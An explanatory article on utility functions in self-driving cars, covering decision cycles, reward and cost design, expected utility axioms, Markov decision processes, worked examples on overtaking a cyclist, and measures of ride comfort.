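# Utility functions in self-driving cars: weighing comfort, safety and speed, and the risk of a fixed base behaviour

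## How a self-driving car chooses what to do next

A self-driving car can steer, accelerate and brake with little or no input from a person. Some carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Other systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving, handle steering and speed while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. In both cases, the software must decide many times a second where the car should be over the next few seconds and how fast it should get there.

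Nearly all of these choices are minor: how much room to leave a cyclist, whether to brake early and gently or late and hard, whether to wait behind a stopped van or pull round it. Each involves a small trade-off between comfort, time and risk, and the software needs some basis for choosing. Public debate has more often focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to sacrifice when someone must die. Roff (2018) argued in *The folly of trolleys* that this thought experiment misdescribes how the cars work, because a car makes a long series of decisions with uncertain results rather than a single decision with known ones.

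### One decision cycle

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 km/h along a street with one lane in each direction. A delivery van has stopped ahead of it in the same lane with its hazard lights on. An oncoming car is 80 metres away, and the van blocks the self-driving car's view of part of the pavement.

The cycle begins with sensing. On a Waymo vehicle, cameras pick up the hazard lights and any road signs, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) gives the exact shape of the van, and radar tracks the speed of the oncoming car, even in rain or fog. The vehicle also uses a detailed map. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone to sense their surroundings.

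The software uses these readings to estimate the *state*, a description of the car and its surroundings at one moment, including positions, speeds and signals. It has to estimate because no sensor shows whether somebody is standing behind the van. Roff contrasts this with chess, where a program has the position of every piece. She thinks driving fits a mathematical model called the partially observable Markov decision process, in which a system assigns probabilities to the states it might be in and acts on those probabilities.

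The car next predicts what its possible actions could lead to. An *action* is what the car does at one step, and the *transition probability* is the probability that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. Suppose that if the car pulls out now, there is a 70 per cent chance that the oncoming driver slows down and a 30 per cent chance that the driver keeps going and forces the car to brake halfway round the van. These probabilities depend on the car's action because other drivers react to it. For this reason, Waymo trains and tests its software in simulations where the surrounding traffic responds, instead of only replaying recorded drives.

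The software then needs some options to compare. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. It can be a whole drive, but planning software usually works on the next few seconds. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model that the chipmaker has tested on city roads, a trajectory consists of 64 points a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. The actions behind it are pairs of numbers, one for acceleration and one for how tightly the path curves. For the car behind the van, three candidates stand out:

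- stop and wait for the van to leave;
- pull round it at once;
- slow down, let the oncoming car pass, and then pull round.

Aurora, a company that develops self-driving trucks, gives a clear account of what happens to such candidates. As Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains, one part of its software proposes a broad set of possible behaviours, leaving out any that the truck could not physically perform. Another part ranks them. The truck begins to follow the candidate with the highest score, takes in new sensor readings, and goes through the whole process again many times per second. The research planner *SparseDriveV2* (2026) puts the selection step in one line:

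τ* = arg max s(τ, o)

Here *o* is what the sensors observe, τ is a candidate from a list fixed in advance, *s* is its score, and τ* is the highest-scoring candidate.

The car follows only the first part of the chosen trajectory before a new plan replaces it. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to get from camera images to a plan, which allows about ten plans a second. If the oncoming driver stops and flashes the headlights, the probabilities change, and pulling round the van may now score highest even though it didn't a moment earlier.

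A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that picks an action in each state. It may be the whole system that proposes and ranks options, or a single neural network that turns images into steering. Because the car can't observe the full state, a policy often takes recent history as input. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) defines its policy as a map from past observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action.

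The steps of the cycle can be separate programs or parts of a single one. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes the older design at the robotaxi developer Motional as a chain of modules for perception, tracking, prediction and rule-based planning. Each module passed on only the information that engineers had selected, so the chain lost useful context and compounded small errors. Developers have since moved towards one or a few large networks trained "end to end", which means that training uses errors in the final driving output to adjust every part at once.

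### Utility, reward, cost and score

Several fields worked on this kind of problem before it reached the road, and each brought its own word for the number that says how good an outcome is. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set the terms side by side:

| Field | Number for a whole trajectory | Number for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Utility theory | utility | no separate term |
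| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Motion planning and control theory | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed |
| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness (close, but not identical) | no separate term |

A *utility function* gives each state or trajectory a number, higher for what is preferred. A *reward function* is its per-step form, which developers use to train a policy by reinforcement learning, that is, by letting it try actions and strengthening those that earn more. Without discounting, the link between the two is addition:

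U(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Each term *R* is the reward for taking an action in one state and arriving in the next. A cost function carries the same information with the sign reversed. A planner that adds 3 points for a hard brake and looks for the lowest total will make the same choice as one that subtracts 3 and looks for the highest. The ultimate aim is to maximise *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

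A planner's score usually covers only the next few seconds, but much of what makes a drive good or bad, such as whether the car arrives at all, comes at the end. The score of a six-second trajectory therefore has to serve as a proxy for everything that follows it. If it is a poor proxy, a car can pick the best-scoring option in every planning cycle and still drive badly.

### Where the preferences sit

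A car that waits behind a stopped van and one that immediately pulls round it reflect different preferences. Those preferences can come from an explicit scoring function in the car, a reward that developers use only during training, or recordings of human driving that a network learns to imitate.

Explicit scoring is the easiest to inspect. *NTR* (2026), another research planner, predicts six sub-scores for each candidate trajectory: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the correct direction, time to collision, progress, and comfort. It combines them using weights that its designers set at run time and change from benchmark to benchmark. In one configuration, time to collision and progress each have a weight of 5, and comfort has a weight of 2. Anyone with access to the code can read these weights and change them without retraining the network.

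A scoring function can be a separate component and still be hard to interpret. Engineers have written some firm limits into Aurora's separate ranker, such as a rule against leaving the roadway. But most of its criteria for good driving are learned from expert human drivers, using a method that looks for a reward that makes their recorded choices the most probable. Motional trains its ranker to balance safety, comfort and similarity to human driving. A scorer can also draw on people's opinions. For the dataset *WOD-E2E* (2025), human raters scored trajectories out of ten, deducting points for faults such as near misses and needless braking. Safe and feasible trajectories scored at least 6.

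Alpamayo-R1 uses a reward only during training. The model first learns by imitation. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it, scoring both the quality of the reasoning it writes out before acting and the trajectory it produces. The trajectory score has three terms, each with its own weight: squared distance from what an expert driver did, whether the trajectory leads to a collision, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. A further penalty applies when the model moves far from the version trained by imitation. After training, the reward affects trajectories only through the network's parameters, so a developer who decides that jerk should have counted for more has to train the model again.

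A car that learns to drive purely by imitating people may have no formula to revise. Goff and colleagues built the steering policy of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, without hand-coded driving rules. In one test, they checked whether the car settles into a good position in its lane, which they defined as wherever a human driver would settle, even if that is not the centre. Nobody had to decide how far from the kerb the car should keep. The software left speed to a conventional cruise control that holds a set pace and slows for vehicles ahead, so the car combined a learned preference about steering with an engineered one about speed.

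Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI at Tesla, argues against writing such trade-offs into code by hand. In an example reported by Teslarati, a car must either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid it. He calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that a network trained on human driving learns human values along with driving skill. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying that Tesla gave up its older modular code because "codifying human values was really difficult". It is difficult, since a programmer would have to decide, for example, how splashing a pedestrian compares with spending a second in the wrong lane. But human drivers also speed and follow too closely, and a network that copies them has no built-in way to separate their good judgement from their bad habits.

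### What developers disclose

Commercial systems tend to mix these arrangements. Waymo earlier relied heavily on data from manual driving. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that receives rewards and penalties in simulation. On the road, a separate layer checks every trajectory the model proposes, and according to Waymo's 2026 account, it tests them against physical limits and traffic law. Comfort is assessed in a different part of the system, the Critic, a model that reviews real and simulated drives for safety, legality, how smoothly the car takes a turn and how the braking feels. On this description, the onboard check could pass a trajectory that is lawful and safe but jerky, so the preference against it would have to come from training.

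Other companies also combine learned driving software with rules. NVIDIA says the software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end network for core driving and runs a classical safety system in parallel. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of NVIDIA's full system. The truck developer Torc trains its modules by reinforcement learning and adds rule-based guardrails.

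Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further towards a single network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met its safety bar at the scale it operates at. Waymo has an interest in saying so, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favour its own head start. Understanding AI thinks both sides exaggerate the difference between their approaches. Waymo also trains its network end to end, and Wayve's diagram of its supposedly unified model contains a "safety expert sub-system", about which Understanding AI could find no details.

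The details that companies keep private are mostly numbers. Waymo names the qualities that its Critic looks for, but neither of its two accounts gives their weights, so a reader cannot work out how many seconds of delay the company would accept to spare a passenger one hard brake. Bagnell and Hu do not give the weights used at Aurora and Motional either. Elluswamy identifies human data as a source of Tesla's values but does not say how much an explicit reward contributes. When Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving in November 2026, it announced a 25-fold improvement in how often a human has to step in at critical moments but did not publish the underlying rate, as Faisal (2026) noted in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. Research papers contain much more detail about scoring, but they describe prototypes and benchmark entries, which may differ considerably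 from the software in a car on sale.

### Base behaviour

A self-driving car's *base behaviour* is how it drives as shipped, set by its default utility function and policy. It includes what engineers wrote down, such as a limit on leaving the roadway, and what they never wrote down, such as the distance from the kerb that a network learned from its training data. Every car with the same software shares the same base behaviour, so a dangerous habit, such as passing stopped vans too closely, is repeated across a fleet rather than limited to one driver.

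Engineers can test a fixed base behaviour before release, and other road users can learn what to expect from it. But there are also reasons to want one that can change. Waymo's process is designed to correct faults: the Critic flags poor driving, engineers generate better alternatives and retrain the model, and the new version is released only after simulation and a safety review. People might also want changes that don't correct a fault. Knox and colleagues observe that passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators have different interests in how a car drives, and that values and driving culture vary by region, so the ideal might be many reward functions, or a single one that takes the context as an input. And a behaviour that nobody would choose today may persist because it has become hard to change, which is known as lock-in.

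Developers therefore have to decide what to fix in a car's base behaviour and what to leave open to change, who should be able to change it, and on what evidence.

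## Preferences over driving states as expected utility

The planners described so far rank their options by a single number. That only makes sense if one number can express how good an option is when its outcome is uncertain, such as overtaking, which will probably save time but might end in a crash. Utility theory sets out the conditions under which one number can do this. Its founders had human choices in mind, but it applies to any system that chooses between options. For a car, "preference" means only that the planner ranks one option above another.

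The theory compares *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Overtaking a cyclist is a lottery whose outcomes include a clean pass, an abandoned attempt and a collision. A guaranteed outcome also counts as a lottery, with a probability of 1.

### Four conditions on a ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions, or axioms, from the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In driving terms, they are:

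- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the planner ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.
- *Transitivity*: if waiting behind a van ranks at least as high as creeping past it, and creeping past ranks at least as high as pulling out at speed, then waiting ranks at least as high as pulling out at speed.
- *Continuity*: if a clean overtake ranks above following a cyclist, and following ranks above a collision, then some gamble between the clean overtake and the collision ranks exactly equal to following.
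- *Independence*: if one plan ranks at least as high as another, it still does when both carry the same added chance of the same third outcome, such as a 30 per cent chance that a level crossing closes and stops the car either way.

The usual argument for completeness is that an agent has to act. A car that reaches a stopped van will either wait or pass, and according to *Preferences and Utility*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, acting amounts to ranking one outcome over the other. But the people who specify the car's preferences may have no such ranking. They may be unsure how a cyclist's fright at a close pass compares with a minute of a passenger's time, and many philosophers think a rational person need not have a view. The software will still act as if the two had been ranked, even if nobody considered the question.

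Transitivity rules out circular rankings. The standard argument for it is the money pump, in which somebody who ranks A above B, B above C and C above A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. A car would lose time instead. Suppose a planner ranks waiting above creeping forward, creeping forward above pulling out, and pulling out above waiting. If it compares its current plan with one alternative in each planning cycle, it could keep switching and never get past the van. Some philosophers defend circular rankings when different features matter in different comparisons, such as speed in one and safety in another. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option shouldn't depend on which other options it is compared with.

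Independence conflicts with how many people actually choose. In a version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953, many people take a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many also take a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function *u* fits both choices. After cancelling what the options share, the first choice requires

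0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($2.5m) + 0.01 × u($0)

and the second requires exactly the reverse. People seem to put a special value on certainty, and passengers may do so too when they have a train to catch. One response is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that missing the train after giving up a sure arrival counts as worse than missing it when the journey was always doubtful. The state then has to record what the car could have done instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also raises a more general worry, which is that redescription can rescue any choice at all, however odd.

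### What the theorem guarantees

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose averages reproduce it. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, has since written out the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. For an action *a* in a state *s*, the average is

EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′)

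Here *s′* is a possible next state, P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability of reaching it, U(s′) is its utility, and Σ is the sum over all possible next states. The planner chooses the action with the highest total.

The proof assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, every outcome in between ranks equal to some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and the worst outcome. The chance of the best outcome in this gamble is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility, which is the lottery's expected utility. Since a larger chance of the best outcome is better, the lottery with the higher expected utility ranks first.

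The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so a developer can convert every utility from seconds to minutes without changing any decision. Other changes of scale can alter decisions. Russell and Song's Berkeley lecture slides, *Rational Decisions*, use the values 0 and 40 for one option and 20 and 30 for another. With equal chances, the second option has the higher average, 25 against 20. Squaring all four values keeps them in the same order but gives the first option the higher average, 800 against 650. A planner that averages over outcomes therefore needs utilities that reflect how much worse a near miss is than a hard brake, not just their order.

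The theorem doesn't determine which preferences are good. A utility function that rewards hard braking can satisfy the axioms as well as one that penalises it. The theorem also provides no common scale for different people, so a planner that offsets a cyclist's discomfort against a passenger's saved time relies on a value judgement that the theorem doesn't supply. Nor does the theorem require the machine to contain a utility formula. Russell and Song point out that a lookup table can play perfect noughts and crosses without representing any utilities or probabilities. Similarly, a network that learned to drive by imitation might act as if it were maximising some utility function, although its training doesn't ensure that its choices satisfy the axioms.

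### Fixing a utility with a gamble

The gamble in the proof can also be used to measure utilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, somebody likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. An interviewer offers a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and changes the odds until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. Russell and Song apply the method to instant death, comparing a one-in-a-million chance of it with a payment of $50.

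For a car behind a cyclist, the certain outcome might be a delay of 20 seconds. The gamble is between a clean pass, which costs 2 seconds, and a collision, which costs an unknown amount *C*. Suppose the person whose preferences the car should follow finds the two options equal when the chance of a collision is one in a million. Then

20 = 0.999999 × 2 + 0.000001 × C

and C is about 18 million seconds, or 208 days.

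This calculation uses seconds as a unit of utility, and they need not match seconds on the clock. *Comparing rewards*, part of a robotics textbook (LaValle, 2020), shows why a raw quantity can be a poor measure of utility. It compares three options: €1,000 for certain, a coin toss for €2,000 or nothing, and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of winning €3,000 and a one-third chance of losing €3,000. All three are worth €1,000 on average, but few people would consider them equivalent. Time can be a poor measure too, since a ten-minute delay may be more than ten times as bad as a one-minute delay if it makes a passenger miss a flight. The penalties in the cyclist example are therefore in equivalent seconds, so a hard brake can count for more than the time it takes.

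In LaValle's procedure, a designer asks the client to rank lotteries, makes sure the answers obey the axioms, and derives the cost function from them. He reports that a major criticism of the framework is that this is impractical, because the number of possible lotteries is enormous. The wording of the questions can also change the answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the outcomes were given as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the programme with a certain result over the gamble, but only 22 per cent did when the same outcomes were given as deaths. An engineer who asks about safe arrivals may therefore end up with a different C from one who asks about crashes.

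### A car behind a cyclist

Suppose now that C is still open and that overtaking can also go wrong without a collision. The car can follow the cyclist until the road widens, at a cost of 20 seconds, and for the moment following carries no collision risk. If it overtakes, there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome of overtaking | Probability | Cost in equivalent seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | 98 per cent | 2 |
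| Aborted pass with hard braking | about 2 per cent | 30 |
| Collision | one in a million | C |

The car should choose the action with the lowest expected cost. For overtaking, that cost is

0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 30 + 0.000001 × C = 2.56 + 0.000001 × C

Overtaking wins if this comes to less than 20, which means that C must be below about 17.4 million seconds, or 202 days.

A figure of 202 days may be more than enough for a scraped mirror, but it is very little for a death. If a cyclist would otherwise have lived another 40 years, and each second of that time counts only as much as a second of delay, C is already 1.26 billion. The car should then overtake only if the chance of killing the cyclist is below about one in 72 million.

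The probability matters as much as the utility. The table shows how the decision changes with the chance of a collision, for two values of C:

| Chance of collision | Overtake if C is below | Choice if C is 10 million seconds | Choice if C is 50 million seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.74 million seconds (20 days) | follow | follow |
| 1 in 1 million | 17.4 million seconds (202 days) | overtake | follow |
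| 1 in 10 million | 174 million seconds (5.5 years) | overtake | overtake |

Two cars with the same utility function can therefore behave differently because one has better brakes or a clearer view. Different utility functions can also lead to the same choice, as in the first and last rows, so watching a car overtake once reveals little about the utility its software assigns to a collision.

The decision is much less sensitive to the chance of an aborted pass than to the chance of a collision. A tenfold rise in the chance of an aborted pass, from 2 to 20 per cent, would lower the limit on C from 17.4 million to 12.4 million seconds, a drop of less than a third. A tenfold rise in the chance of a collision would cut the limit to a tenth. Aborted passes are common enough to count in ordinary test driving. The chance of a collision matters most but is the hardest to measure, because one-in-a-million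 collisions are too rare to count that way.

### Choices that lead to further choices

The example treats following as a single decision with a fixed penalty, but a car that follows for a few seconds can look again and overtake later. The usual model for such sequences of decisions is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

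The best possible plan in such a process satisfies the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state *s*, the expected total of discounted rewards if the car makes the best possible choices from then on. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the next step alone, and V(s′) is the value of the state where that step ends. The sum averages over possible next states, and maxₐ selects the action with the highest average. V appears on both sides of the equation, so software usually starts with a guess for each state's value and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

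In the cyclist example, the equation lowers the expected penalty for waiting. Suppose the car follows for 5 seconds. It then has a 50 per cent chance of finding the road clear and passing with negligible risk, at a penalty of 2 seconds, and a 50 per cent chance of having to follow for the other 15 seconds. With no discounting, the expected penalty for following first is 5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 15 = 13.5 seconds instead of 20. Overtaking at once is now better only if C is below 10.9 million seconds. The utility of a collision is unchanged, but waiting has become more attractive, so a planner that ignored its later options would take too many risks.

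De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, built a small process of this kind. A state consists of the car's position, direction, speed and steering angle. An action combines one of three accelerations with one of five steering rates. The intended steering action succeeds with probability 0.8, and each neighbouring one happens instead with probability 0.1. The reward combines progress along the route with penalties for breaking traffic rules and for getting too close to others. The proximity penalties are about ten times as large as those for traffic violations, so that the car does not risk a collision to obey a lane rule.

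*Markov probabilistic decision making of self-driving cars* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2018), an earlier simulation study, shows how directly reward values shape a car's behaviour. On a two-lane highway with one other vehicle, the car received 1,000 points for leaving the other vehicle behind, lost 1,000 for a collision, and lost 30 for every second in the left lane. The discount factor was 0.9 per action. The resulting policy moved left to pass a slower vehicle and held back when the gap was closing quickly. Once in front, the car accelerated at 4 m/s², the most the model allowed. Guan and colleagues had set the reward formula's comfort term to zero, and discounting made the 1,000 points worth more the sooner the car received them. Ignoring the left-lane penalty, the same rewards would also rank a pass with a one-in-four chance of collision above staying behind forever.

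### When the car cannot see the full state

Both of these models assume that the car knows which state it is in. The *partially observable* version, which Roff thinks fits driving, drops that assumption and adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) represents the observation as the true state with entries masked out for vehicles that the sensors miss, plus random noise. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) gives the example of a car at a junction that must use sound to tell whether an ambulance is near and camera images to tell the colour of the traffic light.

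The probabilities that the car gives to the states it might be in make up its *belief*. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, it updates the old belief *b* to a new one:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum over old states predicts where things should be now. The first factor raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely and lowers that of the others, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose the car puts the chance of a pedestrian behind a stopped van at 2 per cent, then edges forward and detects nobody. If it had a one in ten chance of missing a pedestrian who was there, the probability that one is there falls to about 0.2 per cent. Edging forward gained almost no distance, but in a partially observable process the information it provided can justify the delay.

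Exact solutions are out of reach for real traffic, because the planner must consider every possible belief as well as every possible state. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vec-QMDP*, describe an approximation that is fast enough for a car. Their planner draws 64 scenarios from its belief about what other road users will do, works out the value of each of nine manoeuvres in each scenario, and averages:

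Q(b, a) ≈ (1/K) × Σ [R(s, a) + γ × Vₖ(s′ₖ)]

Q is the estimated value of action *a* under belief *b*, K is the number of scenarios, and Vₖ is the value of the state that follows in scenario *k*. This is the expected utility formula again, but it uses a sample of outcomes instead of the full list. On nuPlan, a benchmark of simulated urban driving, the planner got its best scores in 14 milliseconds, not counting perception and prediction.

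The planner's speed depends on the simplifying assumption that, within each scenario, all uncertainty disappears after the first action. The planner can therefore assign little value to edging forward for a better view, because under that assumption everything will soon be known anyway. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully capture this kind of deliberate information gathering.

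Sampling can also miss rare events. If a collision has a probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one of 64 ordinary samples contains it is about one in 15,600. In nearly every planning cycle, C would drop out of the average, and the estimated penalty for overtaking would be 2.56 seconds whatever value the developers had given to a collision. Jin and colleagues reduce this problem in a second planning stage, where they sample dangerous behaviour by the most relevant road users more often than it really occurs and give those samples correspondingly less weight in the average.

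Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, consider sampling-based solvers unreliable for rare events and take a different approach. They focus on hidden traffic and cite three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV blocked a Waymo car's view of a car, a cyclist and a turning vehicle. Their planner tracks every position that a hidden, rule-abiding road user could occupy and keeps a safe fallback for all of them, while optimising its cost function for the most likely course of events. This guarantee doesn't depend on how probable a hidden cyclist is, and the planner uses expected cost only to choose among plans that keep such a fallback.

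### Is any collision risk worth a faster trip?

Continuity has the uncomfortable consequence that, however bad a collision is, a small enough chance of one is worth taking for a faster trip. In the cyclist example, overtaking has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of a collision is below 17.44 divided by C. If C were a trillion seconds, the limit would be about one in 57 billion.

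Many people think that some outcomes should never be traded off in this way. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose theory includes a related axiom, gave the example of gaining one cent along with a very small chance of death. His axiom implies that this is better than gaining nothing if the chance is small enough, a result Arrow admitted may sound outrageous. Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, proves that Arrow's axiom amounts to ignoring sufficiently rare events, whatever their consequences, and proposes replacing it with one that requires sensitivity to them. On her account, no chance of death is small enough to justify getting one cent instead of half a cent, but a small chance may be acceptable for a medicine that cures an otherwise incurable cancer. Saving eighteen seconds behind a cyclist seems closer to gaining the cent than to getting the medicine.

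The usual reply is that people already accept such gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that people who refuse to risk their lives for $10 would presumably still cross a street to pick up a $10 note, despite a very small chance of being run over. Every car trip also carries some chance of a fatal collision, which a car can come close to avoiding only by staying parked. Following the cyclist is risky too, since another driver may hit the slow car from behind. If the collision risk were 0.4 in a million for following and 1 in a million for overtaking, the limit on C would rise from 202 to about 336 days, because only the difference in risk counts.

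Making C infinite doesn't solve the problem, because any action with a non-zero chance of a collision would have an infinite expected cost, and the planner would treat a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-ten risk as equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite value as one of four main challenges to expected utility theory, along with incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. A rule that ranks collision risk strictly above everything else avoids the infinities and deliberately violates continuity, but a car using it would follow the cyclist for an hour to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

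It is also hard to say where trading should stop. Suppose somebody faces a chain of outcomes, each worse than the last: a short delay, a hard brake, a minor injury, a serious injury, a death. At each step, they would rather take a 1 per cent chance of the worse outcome than the certainty of the one before it. Substituting down the chain, they should accept a one-in-100-million chance of death to avoid a certain short delay. To refuse, they must reject either a trade between two neighbouring outcomes or the substitution. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, examine an argument of this type by the philosopher Larry Temkin. They find a flaw in his version, give a better proof, and suggest that the best response might be to doubt continuity even between close neighbours. Gustafsson (2022) instead uses money-pump arguments to defend all the axioms, including continuity.

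The street-crossing reply shows that people accept small risks for money, but not that they should. It also leaves out who bears the risk. Somebody who crosses a street for $10 risks their own life, while a car that overtakes a cyclist endangers the cyclist to save its passenger time. This is a good reason to set a higher C for harm to people outside the car, or to limit the risk the car may impose on them. It is a weaker reason to reject every trade between risk and time, because any moving car makes one.

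### Correct utilities with wrong probabilities

A car with the right utilities can still make bad choices if its probabilities are wrong. The computer scientist Stefano Ermon gives an example in Davey (2017), *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability*. If the chance that another car cuts in is 0.1 and the software estimates it at 0.01, it may make a fatal decision. Suppose C for the cyclist is 50 million seconds and the true chance of a collision is one in a million. Overtaking then has an expected cost of 52.56 seconds, so the car should follow. If the software estimates the chance at one in 10 million, it calculates a cost of 7.56 seconds and overtakes.

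The probability of a collision and its penalty C enter the sum only as a product, so this car makes the same decision as one with the right probability and a C one-tenth as large. Someone who sees it pass too many cyclists can't tell from that behaviour alone whether its values or its predictions are at fault. The distinction matters for repairs, because raising C tenfold would correct this decision but make the car far too cautious wherever its estimates were already accurate.

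When a planner scores many candidate trajectories with some random error and picks the highest-scoring one, it is likely to pick one whose score is too high. Russell and Song call this the optimizer's curse. With ten equally good candidates and independent, normally distributed errors, the winning score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Considering more trajectories gives the planner more chances to find a good one, but also more chances to find one whose danger it has underestimated.

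One precaution is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. Suppose the evidence only shows that the chance of a collision is between one in 10 million and one in 100,000, and C is 10 million seconds. Overtaking then has an expected penalty of between 3.56 and 102.56 seconds. A car using the maxmin expected utility rule evaluates each action at the least favourable probability in the range, so it would follow the cyclist. Critics consider the rule too cautious, because it ignores everything except the worst case. A variant takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected utilities, but somebody has to choose that weight as well.

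No such rule helps with a possibility that the model leaves out. Ermon's example is black ice that the car has failed to detect. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) illustrates the same problem with a case in which one vehicle completely hides another road user. The planner SparseDrive dropped the hidden road user from its model of the scene and planned a route across the path that the road user later took. BeyondSight kept a hypothesis about where the road user might be and left more room. A larger penalty for collisions could not have corrected SparseDrive's plan, because a collision with a road user missing from the model has a probability of zero, which makes the expected penalty zero however large the penalty is.

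## Measuring comfort and speed and combining them with other aims

The cyclist example assumed penalties of 2 seconds for a clean pass and 30 for an abandoned one. A planner has to calculate such numbers from things it can measure or predict. An *attribute* is one measured aspect of driving that counts in the utility function, and its *weight* is the number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. Comfort and speed are harder to score than they seem, because the motion a car can measure many times a second is only an indirect guide to how passengers feel and when they arrive. Researchers turn that motion into a score in many different ways.

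### Measures of comfort

The simplest measures of comfort are *longitudinal acceleration*, which passengers feel when the car speeds up or brakes, and *lateral acceleration*, which pushes them sideways in a bend. *An Integrated Framework of Decision Making and Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) bases its comfort penalty on the squares of both, so the penalty for braking at 4 m/s² is four times that for braking at 2 m/s².

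Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, distinguishes a driver who eases onto the brake from one who stabs at it, even when both reach the same peak deceleration. Going from 0 to 2 m/s² of braking over one second is a jerk of 2 m/s³, and doing it in a fifth of a second is 10 m/s³. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) splits jerk into longitudinal and lateral parts. The lateral part includes the product of braking and turning, so a car that brakes in a bend jerks its passengers sideways even if the steering wheel stays still.

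Jerk is harder to measure, because calculating it from acceleration readings amplifies their noise. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes several measurement faults in Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA driving simulator. The code doubles every jerk value and uses a time window so short that noise inflates the result. It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians. With a limit of 0.95 radians per second (about 54 degrees per second), the code fails any car that turns faster than 0.95 degrees per second. It would therefore fail a car that takes six seconds to make a right-angle turn, an average of 15 degrees per second.

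Many developers penalise steering instead. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists 21 papers with a steering cost, five with a braking term and four with a jerk penalty. Steering is convenient to penalise because the policy outputs it directly, but passengers feel the resulting sideways acceleration. For a given steering angle, this acceleration grows roughly with the square of speed, so the same small angle produces about 36 times as much at 30 m/s as at 5 m/s. A fixed steering penalty that suits a motorway will therefore be too strict in a car park.

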